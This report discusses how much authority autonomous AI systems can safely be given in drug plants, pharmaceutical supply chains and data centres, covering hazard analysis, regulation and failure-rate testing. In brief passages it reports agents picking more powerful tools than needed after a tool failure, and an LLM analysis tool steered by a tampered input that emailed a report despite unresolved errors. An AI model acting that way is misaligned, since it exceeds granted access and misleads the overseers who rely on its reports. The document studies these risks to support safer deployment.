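# Reliability and trust requirements for autonomous AI in drug production, supply chains and data centres

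## What is being handed over, and to which kinds of AI system

In industry, autonomous AI is software that changes a physical process, a stock of goods or a computing service without a person approving each change. Drug manufacturers, their suppliers and data-centre operators have relied on automatic controls for decades, but engineers wrote their rules. The newer systems learned their behaviour from data or by trial and error, so nobody can check them by reading the rules. Whoever approves such a system needs other evidence that it will do its job and that its failures will be tolerable. The amount and kind of evidence needed depend on what the system is allowed to change.

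One task that could be handed over is controlling the sugar feed of a bioreactor, the vessel in which living cells make a biological medicine. Too little or too much glucose alters how the cells grow and what they produce. In 2018, *From Physics to Bioengineering* described industrial control of such processes as mostly "open loop", meaning that a process follows a schedule engineers fixed in advance and measurements taken along the way do not correct it. The paper attributes this to history, reproducibility and regulatory restrictions. Process engineers write the schedule, operators carry it out, and the quality unit (the staff legally responsible for approving procedures, records and batches) has to agree to changes. After a handover, a controller would use a live glucose reading to run the pump. A mistake can ruin the batch, and if nobody notices, a substandard medicine can reach a patient.

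The equivalent in the supply chain is a replenishment order. A planner looks at stock, open orders and forecast demand in the company's enterprise resource planning (ERP) software and orders, say, more vial stoppers. Ordering too few stops the filling line, while ordering too many ties up money in stock until it expires. Regulation is also less clear here. *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Manufacturing* (2023), a discussion paper from the US drug regulator, the FDA, leaves supply-chain management out of its legal analysis and lists scheduling and logistics among the uses for which companies would need regulatory oversight explained.

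Two data-centre tasks could be handed to AI. A facilities engineer chooses the cooling set-point, the temperature that the cooling plant is meant to maintain. Setting it a little too low wastes electricity, and setting it too high leaves less time to react before servers overheat. A software engineer changes server configuration, such as which machines answer which requests, often after a colleague has reviewed the change. A mistake in either task can cause an outage. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked operators who had suffered a significant or worse outage in the past three years what it had cost. Of the 77 who answered, 52% put the cost between $100,000 and $1 million and 19% put it higher.

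### How the plants run today

In a drug plant, sensors and controllers hold temperatures, acidity and flows at their set values. Above them, a manufacturing execution system guides operators through each batch and records what they did. Separate systems hold laboratory results and records of deviations (departures from procedure) and change requests. All of this falls under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legal and guidance rules for making and checking medicines. Two requirements matter most when considering which decisions to hand over: staff may not alter an approved setting without change control (a recorded assessment and approval), and no batch leaves until the quality unit has reviewed its record and released it. In *Accelerating Decision Velocity*, Langer and Vuolo (2026) argue that decisions are slow because people must gather evidence from all these systems and assemble a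 rationale that will survive an inspection, not because plants lack data. They would mostly hand this gathering and assembling to AI.

A data centre combines two operations. The first supplies power and cooling. Grid electricity passes through transfer switches and battery-backed supplies, with generators as backup, and chillers, pumps and fans remove the heat. Engineers protect this operation with spare equipment. Donnellan and colleagues found that 44% of operators most commonly duplicate their power equipment in full and another 40% keep one unit more than they need. The second operation runs the computing services, which engineers change through code and configuration files. A change can reach thousands of machines in minutes. Engineers can often undo a bad one almost as fast, but they can't reverse the damage to an overheated battery. The two operations may belong to different companies,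 since third-party facilities and services now carry more of the surveyed operators' workloads than their own data centres do. A cloud team that approves an AI system for server configuration may therefore have no say over the cooling.

### Fixed models, learned controllers and language-model agents

A fixed model is a trained model whose parameters no longer change in use. It classifies or predicts. One example is a model that inspects filled vials by camera. Some jurisdictions require manufacturers to inspect every filled container of an injectable medicine, and *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), from the international drug-industry association IFPMA, describes deep-learning models that can do this with fewer false alarms than older image software. Testing such a model is comparatively simple. Engineers collect vials whose condition experts have already established,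 keep them out of training, run the model on them, and count the defective vials it passed and the good ones it rejected. These counts are a fair guide to later production if the model always gives the same answer for the same image and later vials resemble the tested ones. Draft Annex 22, the European Union's proposed GMP text on AI, covers such models and excludes generative ones.

A learned controller sets numerical plant values such as feed rates or fan speeds, and the results become its next input. This feedback makes the vial test inadequate. Suppose a glucose sensor drifts until it reads 0.5 grams per litre too low. The controller will then hold the broth 0.5 grams per litre above target for the rest of the run. A test that scored commands one at a time would find no fault, because each command is right for the reading behind it. A poor command can also push the plant into conditions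 missing from the training data, where the next command is likely to be worse. The evidence therefore has to come from whole runs, first in simulation and then on real equipment, that include failed sensors and stuck valves.

*Towards advanced bioprocess optimization* (2023) notes that bioprocessing had made little use of model predictive control, in which a controller computes its next moves from a mathematical model of the process, and that fitting such a model to the behaviour of living cells is difficult. A controller that keeps learning in service adds another problem, because it changes after inspectors have examined it. FDA raised this as an open question in 2023. IFPMA describes most current manufacturing applications as "locked", meaning that they do not keep learning in service.

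An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools or plant controls. Most recent agents run on a language model. They read a request or an alarm, send a command to another program, read the result and choose the next step. The same request can lead to different actions on different days, so one success is weak evidence that the agent will succeed again. No one can list all of an agent's possible outputs beforehand, as they could for a system that only answers "accept" or "reject" or sets a fan speed between 20% and 100%. An agent can do anything its tools and access rights permit. It can also produce a plausible but false statement and then act on it.

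This calls for two kinds of evidence, repeated runs of complete tasks and proof that the surrounding software blocks the actions the agent must never take. Langer and Vuolo would validate one capability at a time rather than "AI" as a whole. Validation here means documented evidence that a system does what it is meant to do under defined conditions. Each capability would have its own list of data it may read and actions it may take, and every new prompt or model version would go through change control. Approving capabilities individually is sensible, but it leaves open what happens when capabilities that passed separately start to interact, or when an agent reads the outputs of a fixed model and sends new set-points to a learned controller.

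The same model can pose different risks depending on how much authority it is given. IFPMA's example is the digital twin, a computer model of a process that predicts, for instance, the yield of an antibody batch. Planners can use the twin to schedule production, or engineers can build it into the control system so that its predictions steer the batch.

### Four levels of authority

Researchers have graded machine authority at least since Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea from that scale to the car industry's levels of automated driving. Four levels are enough for drug plants, supply orders and data centres.

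At the lowest level of delegation, the system advises and a person takes every action that has an effect. GenkiBot, an internal assistant at the contract manufacturer FUJIFILM Biotechnologies, works this way. It drafts deviation records and reviews patterns in their root causes, and trained experts then assess its work, according to Dagens' *A biopharma giant built its own chatbot*, which relays an interview with the company's chief operating officer.

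One level up, the system acts after a person approves. Langer and Vuolo propose a deviation agent that routes a problem to the right people, collects the required evidence and lets the next action proceed only once someone with the proper authority has approved it. The human reviewer is the weak point. IFPMA warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it thoroughly, and a reviewer who has approved many sound proposals may approve the next one without reading it. If this becomes routine, the system has in effect moved up a level, even though nobody decided that it should.

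At the third level, the system acts alone within limits. An example is a learned controller that adjusts cooling set-points within a range chosen by engineers. Much of the safety case can rest on that range, because engineers can work out what the worst permitted temperature would do without understanding the model. However, a controller that stays within the range may still cause damage, for example by wearing out a compressor if it switches between two permitted values every minute.

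At the highest level the system acts alone and sets its own sub-goals. An agent told to cut a server cluster's energy use by a tenth decides for itself whether to move workloads, switch machines off or postpone backups. The approver would have to foresee the agent's plans to write adequate limits. Langer and Vuolo allow agents in drug plants less autonomy. These agents may draft, recommend, route and execute within limits, but may not make the final decision on a batch, change validated process parameters or override a quality gate.

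Whether any system yet operates at the top level of autonomy depends partly on how that level is defined. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) holds that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the role left to the user. It puts The AI Scientist, a system that plans and runs machine-learning research, in its highest class, where the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise intervene. However, a failed experiment on a research computer does little harm, so the example is weak support for giving an agent in a plant the same freedom.

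The same work describes agents that ask for approval only when they fail or reach a high-risk step. Such an agent operates at two of the four levels, which is fine because authority is best set for each action. For example, a plant might let an agent reorder gloves without asking but require a signature before it orders an active ingredient.

### Reliable, safe, trustworthy

Reliability and safety are different properties, though people who argue about these grants of authority often treat "reliable", "safe" and "trustworthy" as synonyms. A reliable system does its task correctly and consistently, while a safe one does no serious harm when it fails. A cooling controller could keep a server hall within its temperature range for two years and still be unsafe, if it would respond to a stuck temperature sensor by slowing the fans and the building had no separate over-temperature protection. The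 older vial-inspection software that IFPMA describes is closer to the opposite case. It is unreliable because it rejects many sound vials, which staff then have to inspect again by hand or discard, but these errors don't harm patients as long as the software seldom passes a cracked vial and the losses don't cause a shortage.

A system is trustworthy for a given task when evidence justifies relying on it. An approver should turn down even a safe and reliable controller if nobody has evidence that it is. The evidence applies only to an intended use, meaning the exact task, inputs and conditions that the approval covers. Two good years at one site do not justify relying on the same controller at a site with different chillers. Trust, by contrast, is people's willingness to rely on a system, whether for good reasons or bad ones.

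### How far adoption has gone

For data centres, the best figures from 2026 come from Donnellan and colleagues, who asked operators where they would be willing to let an AI system make operational decisions, assuming it had been adequately trained on historical data.

| Task | 2025 (630 answers) | 2026 (613 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
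| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as set-points | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing equipment configuration | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

Respondents are much less willing to let AI act directly on equipment. The changes in the two equipment rows since 2025 are small enough to be due to chance in samples of this size. The question did not specify a type of AI, so some respondents may have pictured a tuned cooling controller and others a chatbot. Donnellan and colleagues suspect that many answers are based on reports about consumer chatbots. They add that few organisations have experience with AI built for data centres, and that those with experience are not rushing to publish their results.

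Drug plants use AI but mostly give it little authority. BioSpace's *Drug Manufacturers See Long-Term Opportunity in Climbing AI Use* reports that sites around the world use machine-learning tools and that companies are starting to move from single operations towards control of the whole process. In an International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering survey of 19 technologies, summarised by CHEManager (2025), AI had the most pilot projects but relatively few implementations. In a GlobalData survey of 157 pharmaceutical professionals, reported by Indian Pharma Post (2026), 34% had function-specific AI in use and 25% were piloting it, but these figures cover drug discovery, clinical trials and medical writing as well as manufacturing.

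Software vendors paid for or helped produce some of the other figures, and they have an interest in results that show a gap their products might fill. PharmaSource, working with the vendor MasterControl, found that 24% of contract drug manufacturers had no AI and 54% were running pilots. The vendor Camunda commissioned a survey of 1,150 automation and technology leaders at large US and European organisations. TechTarget's *Trust concerns hinder agentic AI adoption, orchestration* reports the survey's results for pharmaceutical and life-sciences companies without saying how many of the 1,150 worked at such companies. About one in ten agent use cases had reached production in the previous twelve months, and 76% of respondents said that most of their organisation's agents were chatbots or assistants that could only answer questions and summarise text.

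There is less evidence on supply chains. Industrial News' *AI usage moves from pilot to pillar, claims LogiPharma in new report* describes growing investment in predictive AI, based on a commissioned survey of 100 senior supply-chain leaders. A tool that predicts a shortage is only advisory, because a planner still places the order.

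## Deciding which actions an agent may take

An agent's authority can differ from one action to the next, so whoever scopes it has to start with a list of actions, not a name such as "investigation copilot". Drapeau argues in *Pharma's Next AI Problem Is Authority* (2026) that an approver can learn from such a name what a system is supposed to help with, but almost nothing about what it may do.

### Listing the actions

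The list of actions an agent can take should come from its access rights, because its job description covers only what somebody intended. An engineer goes through every account, tool and interface the agent can use and writes down everything they permit. For example, if a quality director starts an agent under her own login to summarise deviation records, the agent can also edit those records and close investigations. Drapeau sees little reason for the agent to inherit such rights, since the director holds them because of her training and accountability. He cites ToolPrivBench, a June 2026 benchmark that tested whether language-model agents pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. They often did, and did so more often after a tool had briefly failed. An approver should therefore assume that an agent will sooner or later use a permission nobody meant it to have.

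A sequence of individually harmless actions can cause harm. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent with separate tools for listing events, changing them and sending email. The agent moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment and tells the user's colleagues why, disclosing private medical information even though every tool worked correctly. An agent with 20 tools has 380 ordered pairs of different tools, too many to discuss one by one, so engineers need to group them. Doshi and colleagues propose labelling each tool by what it can do, how confidential its data are and whether its output can be trusted. Engineers can then look for risky combinations, such as any tool that reads private data followed by any tool that sends data outside the company.

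The first use of the finished list is to remove actions the agent does not need. An agent that only summarises records can do its work without permission to edit them, and removing that permission means nobody has to analyse what its edits might do.

### Finding out what could go wrong

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of several established methods safety engineers use to work out how an action could cause harm. Analysts ask how each part of a system could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. As *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes, they commonly score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores into a risk priority number and use it to rank the failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to cover failures in data, models, tools and human procedures,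 and adds planning and action failures for agents. An analyst using this version should find, for instance, that a changed data format could make an agent read a number of boxes of stoppers as a number of single stoppers.

FMEA is weaker at identifying failures that spread through several components when each appears to work correctly. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a large empirical study of agent software, found that failures rarely stay within one component. For example, an agent using an outdated stock figure can make a sensible plan and then place a properly formatted order for material the plant no longer needs. An analyst who fills in one row per component may miss this sequence.

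HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, has been common in the process industries since the 1970s. A team picks a quantity at one point in the process, such as coolant flow, and combines it with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) extends the method to systems with learned components. For an agent that orders vial stoppers, "no" means a missing order and "early" means an order placed so soon that the stock expires on the shelf. "As well as" may be the most useful guide word for agents, because it makes the team consider what else the agent might do while placing the order, such as cancelling another one.

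HAZOP suits set-points better than open-ended tools, because the guide word "other than" produces a few deviations for a valve but thousands for an agent with a command line. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the number of deviations can explode and that success depends heavily on the team. HAZOP also assumes that problems come from deviations from the design, so a team can miss problems caused by an agent doing exactly what a badly written instruction requires.

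System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to avoid. It grew out of an accident model by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises her central claim that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken part. Analysts map who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. They then check whether each command could create a hazard in any of the four situations set out in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025).

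Take an agent that can start a standby chiller:

- It does not give the command, although a running chiller is failing.
- It gives the command while a technician has the machine open.
- It gives the command in the wrong order, before the pump is running.
- It keeps the chiller on for too short a time, and the hall heats up again.

In the second case, the agent, chiller and sensors may all be working properly. The analysts turn each answer into a constraint, which in this case is that no software can start a chiller under a maintenance lock. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) predicts that hazards arising from the timing or duration of an action will be especially hard to control, because AI can act much faster than the people overseeing it.

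STPA does not estimate how likely a hazard is, and it can miss hazards inside a learned component. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that standard STPA found only some of the hazards found by an extended version, DeepSTPA, which took longer. The researchers were evaluating their own method, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

For an agent in a plant, it makes sense to apply STPA to its commands, HAZOP guide words to the numbers it can set, and FMEA to its tools and sensors. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each FMEA or STPA analysis of a text-to-image system. A plant with real equipment would probably need more people and time, but not necessarily months. Language models can speed up the work, but they also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to such a tool and found that a tampered system description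 could steer its analysis, and that the tool could email a report with unresolved validation errors.

### Rating each action and assigning a level

The approver can rate each action by its worst credible consequence, whether anyone can undo it, and whether someone would notice in time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agent failures by similar criteria: the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy at the time, and the chance of detection before harm occurs. The paper describes its ratings as illustrative judgements that nobody has validated. Autonomy is also hard for an approver to use as a criterion, because the approver is still deciding how much of it to grant.

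Noticing in time comes down to a comparison:

time to detect + time to respond < time to harm

Suppose a server hall overheats 12 minutes after its fans slow down. An alarm sounds after 2 minutes and the technician on site needs 5 minutes to restore the fans, which leaves a margin of 5 minutes. If the night shift ends and the nearest technician lives half an hour away, nobody can restore the fans in time, even though the AI system hasn't changed. For a purchase order, the time to harm usually ends when the supplier stops accepting cancellations, which may be weeks before delivery.

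The level of authority follows from the ratings. Where the harm would be grave and irreversible and there is no margin, the agent may advise but should not be allowed to act. Having a person approve each action is suitable if that person has the time and information to judge the proposal. An agent can act alone within limits if the worst action inside those limits is tolerable, or if people can catch and reverse it in time. Letting it set its own sub-goals requires much more, because every action it could take, and every combination of those actions, would have to pass that test.

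Software outside the agent then has to enforce the decision. Doshi and colleagues propose checking every tool call before it runs, using rules that block some sequences of calls, allow others, require a person's confirmation for some, and make others compulsory. For example, an agent that postpones a delivery should always have to notify the planner of the filling line. They tested the idea on a formal model of their calendar agent. With the rules in place, a program searched all sequences up to a fixed length and found no violations. They had not yet built the enforcement software for a working agent. They also warn that people who receive too many confirmation requests stop paying attention, which is a good reason to require approval for few actions.

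The following table applies the procedure to six actions. The ratings are illustrative, and another site could reasonably reach different ones.

| Place and action | Worst consequence | Can anyone undo it? | Detection against harm | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug plant: select past deviations for an investigation | Plant misses a recurring defect and releases more bad batches | Search yes, released batches only by recall | Possibly never, against days | Advises only |
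| Drug plant: change the glucose-feed set-point | Loss of a batch, or a substandard one if tests miss it | Only partly, since the sugar is already in the broth | Hours until the next laboratory sample, against hours | Acts after approval |
| Warehouse: reorder cartons up to a spending cap | Excess stock or a short stoppage | Usually, until dispatch | Days, against weeks | Acts alone within limits |
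| Warehouse: change a lot from "quarantine" to "released" | Untested material ends up in a medicine | Yes, until someone uses the lot | Next stock check, against the next picking run | No permission |
| Data centre: move workloads between servers | Slow or failed service for many users | Yes, in minutes | Seconds, against minutes | Acts alone within limits |
| Data centre: silence an over-temperature alarm for maintenance | Unnoticed overheating destroys equipment | Alarm yes, equipment no | Possibly not before the next fault, against minutes after it | Acts after approval, with automatic reset |

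The agent would not be allowed to take the action in the quarantine row even if its error rate were very low. Drapeau points out that US drug regulations give the quality unit the responsibility and authority to approve or reject components. Warehouse staff don't have that authority either, however well they know the material.

The two data-centre rows show why frequency is a poor guide to how tightly an action should be controlled. The agent might move workloads hundreds of times a day, and one bad move could slow a service for thousands of people. It might silence an alarm twice a year, with no immediate effect. An FMEA analyst could score bad workload moves 5 for severity, 8 for likelihood and 2 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to a risk priority number of 80. Overheating behind a silenced alarm might score 9, 1 and 8, which gives 72. That ranking would put the tighter control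 on workload moves, even though the overheating is more severe and harder to detect.

The ranking is misleading because multiplying likelihood by damage lets a low likelihood offset damage that nobody can repair. Engineers see a bad workload move within seconds and reverse it. Silencing the alarm removes the warning that gave the technician in the earlier example a 5-minute margin, so every later cooling fault becomes more dangerous. Workload moves are also frequent enough that engineers know roughly how often the agent gets them wrong after a week, but they can learn almost nothing from two silenced alarms a year.

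### Selecting evidence is also a decision

The first row of the table is strict even though the agent only reads records and passes some on, because Drapeau argues that selecting records is already an exercise of authority. Suppose the agent searches ten years of deviations and returns five as relevant but omits a sixth, the most important. A competent reviewer can assess the five correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Checking the agent's report against its sources finds no error, because nothing in it is invented. The consultancy EY similarly argues in *AI in GMP* that a model shapes the evidence base when it determines which past deviations matter. Both pieces argue from principle and offer no measurements.

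Other ways of searching also miss evidence. A keyword search for "stopper" misses an old record that says "closure", and a colleague may forget a case from eight years ago. An agent could well select evidence better than either. But a reviewer can read a keyword query and run it again, and a colleague is answerable for her work. A company that uses an agent has to create equivalent safeguards, for example by fixing the model version, logging the agent's queries and naming a person who answers for the search.

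An omission also matters only if the missing record would have changed the decision. If five records trace a leak to a worn seal, a sixth that does the same adds little, but one describing a leak that came back after engineers had replaced the seal overturns the conclusion. A company can therefore measure how much authority the agent has in practice. It can take closed investigations for which experts agree on the relevant records, give some reviewers the agent's selection and others the complete set, and compare their decisions.

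Even if an agent finds most relevant records, many of its searches can be incomplete. If it finds each relevant record with a probability of 0.95, and its misses are independent, the probability that it finds all six is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, so roughly one such investigation in four would miss at least one record. Real misses probably cluster, because outdated terminology can hide several records at once. Fewer searches would then be incomplete, but those would tend to miss more records. Spot checks help little. If one relevant record is among 2,000 that the agent discarded, a reviewer who reads 100 of them at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

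Drapeau would log what the agent retrieved and what it excluded, and EY also wants the company to be able to trace why. Logging is feasible, but tracing the reasons is much harder with a language model, because the explanation it generates for excluding a record may not be the actual cause. Drapeau notes that a second agent is not necessarily an independent check, since one with the same model or search system may miss the same record.

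Retrieval should have the same consequence rating as the decision that depends on it, so finding old glove invoices needs little control and finding deviations needs a lot. For deviations, the reviewer could run a separate search before seeing the agent's selection, because ordinary review of the finished document is not enough. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI agents to write specifications and production records without adequate review. According to Drapeau, the agency requires an authorised member of the quality unit to review and clear such outputs. That person can catch a wrong specification in a document but cannot tell from the document alone that the agent missed a relevant record.

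### Which general rules apply

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, in road traffic, or in critical digital services such as data centres. Drug plants and warehouses are not on that list. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) further limit the category to operators that a member state has designated as critical entities. The law firm McCann FitzGerald concludes in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that the same system is outside the category when a company without that designation uses it.

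A cooling controller that a designated data centre uses only to save electricity seems to be exempt under the Commission's draft, which excludes systems that merely optimise efficiency or cost and do not directly protect people or equipment from physical harm. The draft also tells operators to consider whether a backup system could prevent the damage. It does not exempt an AI system that controls the fire alarms of a cloud computing centre, and a cooling controller that also shuts down overheating equipment would probably not be exempt either.

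A controller meant to save energy is hard to classify if its failure could start a fire. The Act's definition of a safety component includes anything whose failure endangers people or property. A companion text on regulated products, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), counts an efficiency optimiser in a household gas appliance as a safety component if its failure could lead to fire or carbon monoxide. The Commission's test for infrastructure is narrower, but its examples do not fit that test neatly. The Commission treats one traffic-control system as high-risk because a malfunction could cause collisions, even though the system's key advantage is better traffic flow. It exempts traffic analytics that do not directly trigger any change. A cooling controller does trigger changes, so an operator without independent over-temperature protection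 should not rely on the exemption for optimisers.

A cloud-operations agent that changes server configuration is more clearly outside the Act. The Commission exempts network optimisation and trouble-ticket handling, and only physical harm counts, so even a very expensive outage would not bring the agent under the Act. Classification depends heavily on intended purpose, so an agent that could reach the fire-alarm controls through a forgotten permission would not legally acquire a safety function, though it could still disable the alarms. The inventory of permissions is therefore necessary even for systems outside the Act.

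None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed the date for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the National Law Review reported in July, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the amending law had taken effect. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. Operators who replace an agent's underlying model every few months will need to know what counts as a significant change. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) may still change, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expects the final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in the draft.

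The most specific official advice for operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with other US agencies and partners in six countries for operators of critical infrastructure. It covers cooling controllers in critical infrastructure facilities. CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. It also advises them to keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual control. CISA is stricter about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It expects them to be used mainly in business networks, on data exported from the plant. The advice applies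 to a cloud-operations agent only if the agent can reach the building's controllers.

The US standards institute NIST has so far published plans rather than requirements. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) announced a profile of NIST's AI risk framework for critical infrastructure, covering both ordinary computing and operational technology. Its examples include agents that respond to cyber incidents on their own, and optimisation systems that degrade gracefully and alert a supervisor when conditions worsen. The cooling controller and the cloud-operations agent could both come under the profile if they serve critical infrastructure. Drapeau reports that the preliminary draft of NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI already recommends giving each agent its own permissions, limited to those its role requires.

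## Setting a failure-rate target and the testing needed to show it

Anyone who approves an agent to move server workloads on its own needs a maximum failure rate and enough trials to show that the agent meets it. Both depend on what counts as a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts unauthorised actions and unsafe use of tools as failures, along with wrong results. It counts a case as a success if the system notices that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person. An approver who adopts this definition should also cap the share of cases passed on, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect record by passing on every case.

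The failure-rate target can come from the harm the approver is willing to tolerate, the downtime acceptable for a service, or the error rate of the people who do the work now.

### Tolerable harm

Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, analysts estimate how often an accident would happen without a protective function and how often they could tolerate one. The ratio of the two is the risk reduction they need. The IEC, which publishes the standard, gives the example of a hazard that would kill someone about once in 10 years (IEC, 2022). A safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 would reduce that to about once in 800 years.

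The standard groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the following bands.

| SIL | Used on demand: chance of failing when needed | Used often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
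| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column applies to functions that a plant needs less than once a year on average, such as a trip that shuts equipment down when it overheats. A controller that holds the temperature all day falls under the right-hand column. The figures there are much smaller because each covers only one hour, and 10⁻⁵ per hour is about one dangerous failure in 11 years.

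*SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) expresses the on-demand bands as risk-reduction factors, from 10–100 for SIL 1 up to 10,000–100,000 for SIL 4. The bands are easy to mix up. IEC's overview labels its factor of 80 as SIL 2, although the table beside it puts 80 in SIL 1.

A SIL applies to a complete safety function, including its sensor and its valve or switch, so it makes no sense to sell an AI model as "SIL 2". Lundteigen explains that meeting a level's target failure probability is not enough, because the calculation leaves out some types of failure. Each level therefore also sets requirements for hardware, software, working procedures and tools. She says the current edition of the standard, from 2010, does not permit AI, partly because a trained system's specification is only implicit in its training data and engineers cannot review its code in the usual way.

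The third edition of IEC 61508 may change this. The draft on the website of BSI, the British standards body, covers two classes of AI software, one of them only in combination with another specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. DPS's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, a status page from Albania's standards directorate, gives 29 May 2026 as the date of the final text of the second part. Until the new edition applies, an approver can use the SIL calculations for an AI system but cannot claim that the system meets a SIL.

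### Availability and error budgets

Teams that run online services usually set a target for availability, the share of time or of requests for which the service works. The remainder is the error budget. A target of 99.9% over 30 days allows 43 minutes of failure, and 99.99% allows just over 4 minutes. Failures caused by risky changes and by accidents both use up the budget. When it runs out, teams typically stop all changes except repairs until the service is back within its target.

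Power cuts, hardware faults and human mistakes also use up the allowed downtime, so an agent can have only part of it. Suppose engineers give it 10 of the 43 minutes, it moves workloads 600 times a month, and a bad move causes 2 minutes of downtime. It can then make 5 bad moves a month, or 1 in 120. An agent that averaged exactly that rate would still exceed its 10 minutes by chance in more than a third of months, so the target should be stricter.

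Error budgets suit failures that people can reverse. A wrong drug specification causes no downtime, so a budget measured in minutes would never count it. Such a budget also counts forty one-minute outages the same as one forty-minute outage, even though the long outage may overheat a data hall or cause a missed delivery deadline.

### No worse than the people it replaces

Many managers will naturally want an AI system to make no more mistakes than the current process, and draft Annex 22 takes this approach to fixed models in drug plants. Setting that target requires knowing how often people make mistakes now, which many firms have never measured. Their records contain only the errors that somebody noticed. A planner's mistaken order for stoppers will show up if the filling line stops, but not if a cancelled batch makes the shortage harmless. Firms also often lack a count of the decisions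 made, which they need to turn a count of errors into a rate. Twelve wrong orders is an error rate of 1.2% if the planner placed 1,000 orders, but 0.012% if the planner placed 100,000.

A firm can measure the baseline error rate by mixing cases with known answers into normal work, so that staff do not take special care over them. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If planners make 3 errors in 300 such cases, their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 480 to 1 in 35.

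Comparing two error rates takes still more data. Suppose the planners and the agent each get 1% of orders wrong. The firm needs about 4,900 orders from each to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the agent's error rate is at most half a percentage point higher. If a colleague currently checks the planner's orders, the baseline should be the error rate after that check, because the agent may replace both people.

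An agent with the same error rate as human planners can still do more harm. Planners' errors tend to be scattered, while an agent that misreads a unit of measure may repeat the mistake on every order of that type. Matching the existing process is also not enough if that process is poor. Where errors could injure someone, the tolerable rate of harm should take precedence over the human baseline.

### Counting clean trials

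Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, engineers need a clean run so long that a system failing at rate *p* would complete it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

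| Target failure rate | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed if the plan allows one failure | Claim left after one failure in the shorter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 | 1 in 63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | 1 in 630 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | 1 in 6,300 |

One failure therefore raises the number of trials needed to support the same claim by more than half. Engineers have to choose between the two plans before they start. If they aim for 300 clean trials and extend the test to 470 only when a failure appears, a system at the limit passes nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. Repairing the system after each failure and starting again is even riskier. If the repairs don't work, a system at the limit has a 40% chance of producing at least one clean run in ten attempts. An approver should therefore ask to see the abandoned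 runs as well as the successful one.

A good system can also fail the test. A system that fails at one-tenth of the target rate still has a 26% chance of at least one failure during the run, so a supplier who wants to be confident of passing needs a failure rate well below the target.

The 95% confidence level is a choice, and IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard, required only 70% for component failure rates drawn from earlier use (IEC, 2003). At that level, 1.2/*p* trials without a failure are enough, or 1,200 for a target of 1 in 1,000. However, a system that fails at exactly the target rate would pass such a test 30% of the time.

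### Counting clean hours

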